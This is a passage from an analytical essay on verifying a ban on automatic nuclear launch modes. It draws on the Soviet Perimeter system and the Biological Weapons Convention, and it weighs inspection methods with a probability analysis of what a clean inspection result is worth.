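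*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a similar contrast with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which resembled it, by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. No instrument can detect a launch rule. Engineers could show inspectors a version of the software without the automatic mode, then install another version from a pocket-sized drive.

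Openness is also riskier when the subject is software. Someone who read the code of a command system could learn which radio links it monitors, how long it waits for an answer and which bunker takes over if the capital is destroyed. An enemy could use that to plan an attack on the system. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that both sides had grown used to having their deployments "laid bare". They could accept this because an enemy can't learn how to stop a country from ordering a launch by knowing how many missiles it has.

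### Perimeter

The best-known system that may be able to launch nuclear weapons automatically is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to retaliate even if its leaders were dead. After four decades, outsiders still disagree about how automatic it is.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes Perimeter as a communications system that uses rockets to transmit the launch order directly to missile silos, bypassing every level of command in between. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a "preliminary command" that opened the communication channels. The command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch by itself, but only after it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's main command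 post.

Podvig, who draws largely on interviews and a former Soviet officer's book, says it is unknown how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had. In the version called the "Dead Hand", the post would order a launch automatically once the conditions for a launch were met. Soviet officials considered such a system. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Leaders would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary", according to the translation in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006).

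Podvig concludes that the idea never had enough support and that the system never operated that way. Belyakov's complaint is good evidence that no such system was running in 1985, because he is unlikely to have complained that his colleagues were neglecting something they had already built. It is weaker evidence about later years, and Podvig accepts that Russia's procedures today may differ.

Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, gave a more alarming account. In a passage that a reader quoted beneath Podvig's 2006 article, he wrote that the rockets could launch nearly all Russia's missiles "without human intervention". Podvig replied that silo crews might indeed have nothing to do, but that this had little bearing on whether the response was automatic. They may partly be describing the same equipment, with Blair concerned about who carries out a launch and Podvig about who decides on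 it. If Podvig is right, Perimeter would probably satisfy a rule that a person must decide whether to launch after the events that prompt it, since someone in the reserve post would still have to judge the situation. To confirm this, an inspector would have to know what the equipment lets that person do and whether it can act without them.

Western intelligence had an early chance to notice Perimeter, a Soviet backup launch system. On 13 November 1984 a missile took off from a Soviet test site, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, writes that Western spy satellites monitored the launch, but its significance became clear only after the Cold War. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats a Wired report that Perimeter went into service in 1985 and had been an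 open secret since 1993. By that account, the public abroad didn't know about the system for its first eight years or so.

### A clear ban that failed

The Soviet Union was among the first countries to ratify the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention's ban is clear and broad, but it has no inspections. It forbids developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, while the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had forbidden only their use, as *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) explains. The nuclear clauses in the American AI bills resemble the older protocol in that they forbid only use.

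The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme anyway. Ken Alibek was deputy director of Biopreparat, the civilian organisation at the centre of the programme. He writes in *Biohazard* that a twenty-year expansion began when Moscow endorsed the convention in 1972. He describes more than forty sites. The programme employed as many as 65,000 people.

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Western officials suspected a weapons laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Boris Yeltsin later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak.

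Better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. Western officials knew little about him and were at first cautious about his information, according to The Guardian (2001). When the American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, he denied that the programme existed. In January 1992, nearly 17 years after the convention took effect, Yeltsin conceded "a lag in implementing" it. Alibek reached the United States later that year and confirmed Pasechnik's account. CISSM (2019), a University of Maryland research centre, credits the programme's exposure essentially to Pasechnik rather than to the period's arms treaties or the Soviet collapse.

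An automatic launch mode could be harder to detect than the Soviet programme, which needed factories, test sites and tens of thousands of workers, and had an accident that killed people in a large city. The launch mode might need only a few dozen engineers, and its first visible accident could be a nuclear launch.

### Ways of checking

Governments could begin by declaring their launch procedures, including who must act before a launch and what happens if the leadership is dead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study for the State Department, proposes confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command, and declarations would be among the easiest. They would give other governments something to compare with later evidence, and would require the declaring government to decide these questions for itself. But a declaration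 can't reveal a hidden mode in a launch system, and rivals may disbelieve a true one. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, the United States was sceptical, although Podvig writes that Moscow had neither a plan nor the means for a first strike on American strategic forces.

Foreign officers could also watch an exercise. The host might cut the links between a reserve post and the capital, simulate nuclear explosions, and let the visitors see whether the system waits for a person to act. They would learn that a manual procedure exists and that the crew has practised it. Western satellites recorded the 1984 test, but without this kind of explanation, analysts did not understand its significance. The host could still switch off an automatic mode for the day, and it would have to reveal roughly how long its officers take to respond.

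A demonstration of the hardware would be harder to fake. Under New START, the United States held a one-time exhibition to show Russian inspectors that its B-1B bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In a launch centre, the host could show that the transmitter works only when someone closes a switch by hand, and that no data cable bypasses the switch. Inspectors could check this without reading any code, and the host would reveal less about how to attack the system. But inspectors could still miss a second transmitter elsewhere. Perimeter was designed as that kind of alternative route, and an inspector who saw only Soviet silo crews turning their keys would have learned nothing about it. Hosts can also add a cable more quickly and less visibly than rebuild a bomber.

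If inspectors were allowed to examine software, they could use the "verification zone" inspections proposed in *AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These inspections use limited checks of the software to establish whether any AI in a system could control a regulated function, which for a nuclear command would be sending a launch order. This is the closest published proposal to what the rule needs, but the inspections look for AI, so they could miss a launcher built from a clock and relays.

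Attestation could then detect changes after the inspectors left. A protected chip computes a short fingerprint of the program the machine is running and signs it with a secret key. Inspectors record the fingerprint of the version they approved and compare later readings with it, since changing even one line of code would produce a different fingerprint. This would show that one machine still runs the approved program, but it wouldn't rule out a second machine elsewhere. Both governments would also have to trust the chip. The host wouldn't want its rival's hardware in a command bunker, and the rival would have little reason to believe readings from a chip the host supplied.

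Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the training and large-scale use of AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks on these activities, including whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that many such agreements could probably be verified soon, given political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems for three types of nuclear treaty, although weaker predecessors had failed badly. This makes him cautiously optimistic about verifying AI treaties, but mainly those covering development that uses enormous amounts of computing power.

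Limits on launch systems are harder to verify than limits on training large AI models. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, in buildings that satellites can see, whereas an automatic launch mode could run on an ordinary computer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers putting chips that enforce agreed rules into military systems, but calls the idea "quite speculative". It also leaves open how to verify such a rule without revealing other details of the system's setup.

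Intelligence agencies can monitor another state without its permission. Satellites can find new bunkers and antennas, and intercepted messages might reveal a test. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that countries could make their missiles and bombers easier for each other to monitor from a distance, because it considers on-site inspections politically implausible for now. That would help count launchers but would not show what their software does.

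A defector might be able to explain the software, as Pasechnik explained his institute. But defectors come forward unpredictably, and they know only part of a programme. According to a National Defense University study, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to know about the most important decisions on biological weapons. A programmer who defected from a nuclear command might likewise know that an automatic mode existed but not whether anyone had permission to switch it on.

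### What a clean inspection is worth

If American analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a hidden automatic mode, and an inspection would find such a mode 20 per cent of the time, a clean inspection lowers that chance only to about 8.2 per cent. Among 1,000 such countries, 100 would have the mode and inspectors would find it in 20. The other 80 would pass along with the 900 without it, so 80 of the 980 countries that passed would have the mode. If inspections found it 90 per cent of the time, ten of the 910 countries that passed would have it, or about 1.1 per cent.

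If *p* is the chance before the inspection that the mode exists, and *d* is the chance that the inspection detects it if it does, then the chance that it exists after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Chance before inspection | After a clean result, 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9.1% |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for any of these methods. An exercise staged by the host might belong in the 20 per cent column. Probably no method would belong in the 90 per cent column without access that no nuclear state has offered.

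Repeating a weak inspection helps if each attempt has a separate chance of success. If ten independent inspections, each with a 20 per cent chance of detecting a hidden mode, find nothing, the probability that one exists falls from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. But repeat visits add nothing if the host shows the same rooms every time and the hidden mode is in another building.

The result also goes out of date. If there is a 5 per cent chance that engineers install an automatic mode after the inspectors leave, the risk rises from 1.1 per cent after the excellent inspection to about 6 per cent by the time the inspectors return.

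Inspectors could also accuse an innocent country, because nuclear command systems contain plenty of legitimate automation. If the weaker inspection raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of the countries without a hidden mode, it would produce 45 false accusations for every 20 correct ones. A government that treated every alarm as proof might build its own automatic launcher in response to a hidden mode that didn't exist.

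### Whether an unverifiable ban is worth having

One objection is that a government can't enforce a ban if it can't detect a breach. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that arms control has no outside authority to compel compliance, so states rely mainly on reciprocity. Each side keeps its promise partly because the other could stop keeping its own. If Russia thought a breach would stay hidden, the threat of the other side quitting would do little to deter it.

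An unverifiable ban could also make officials complacent. An American planner who believed a Russian promise might assume that destroying Moscow's command posts would prevent retaliation, but an automatic system that survived could still launch Russia's missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a government can sign a ban while expanding the forbidden programme. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) favours limits that a country imposes on itself because agreements on AI would be hard to verify.

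One argument for a ban is that the United States would keep its whole arsenal even if Russia cheated, and would still have removed one source of accidental war. The United States also gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 for reasons that didn't depend on Soviet behaviour.

A state that cheated secretly would also give up much of what it might hope to gain. An automatic system can frighten an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, which is why Belyakov's proposal included a notification. A leader who wanted to use such a system to win a crisis would have to announce it, so the kind of breach most useful for coercion is also the easiest to detect. But a government might want the system only to make sure that it could retaliate, and the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret.

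Finally, a ban makes it harder for a government to dismiss evidence of a secret programme. Without the Biological Weapons Convention, Gorbachev could have told Western leaders that Soviet laboratories were not their concern. Instead, he had to deny that the biological weapons programme existed, and his successor had to acknowledge it as a broken commitment. A written ban on autonomous launch would put a Russian or Chinese leader in the same position if an engineer defected with plans for such a system.

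These arguments support accepting an unverifiable ban, provided that the United States gives up nothing in return that it would regret losing if the other side cheated. American negotiators could reasonably exchange matching promises or reciprocal visits to launch centres. They shouldn't accept deeper cuts in submarines in return for Russia's promise that a person sits in the reserve post, and STRATCOM should keep planning as though the post might be unstaffed.
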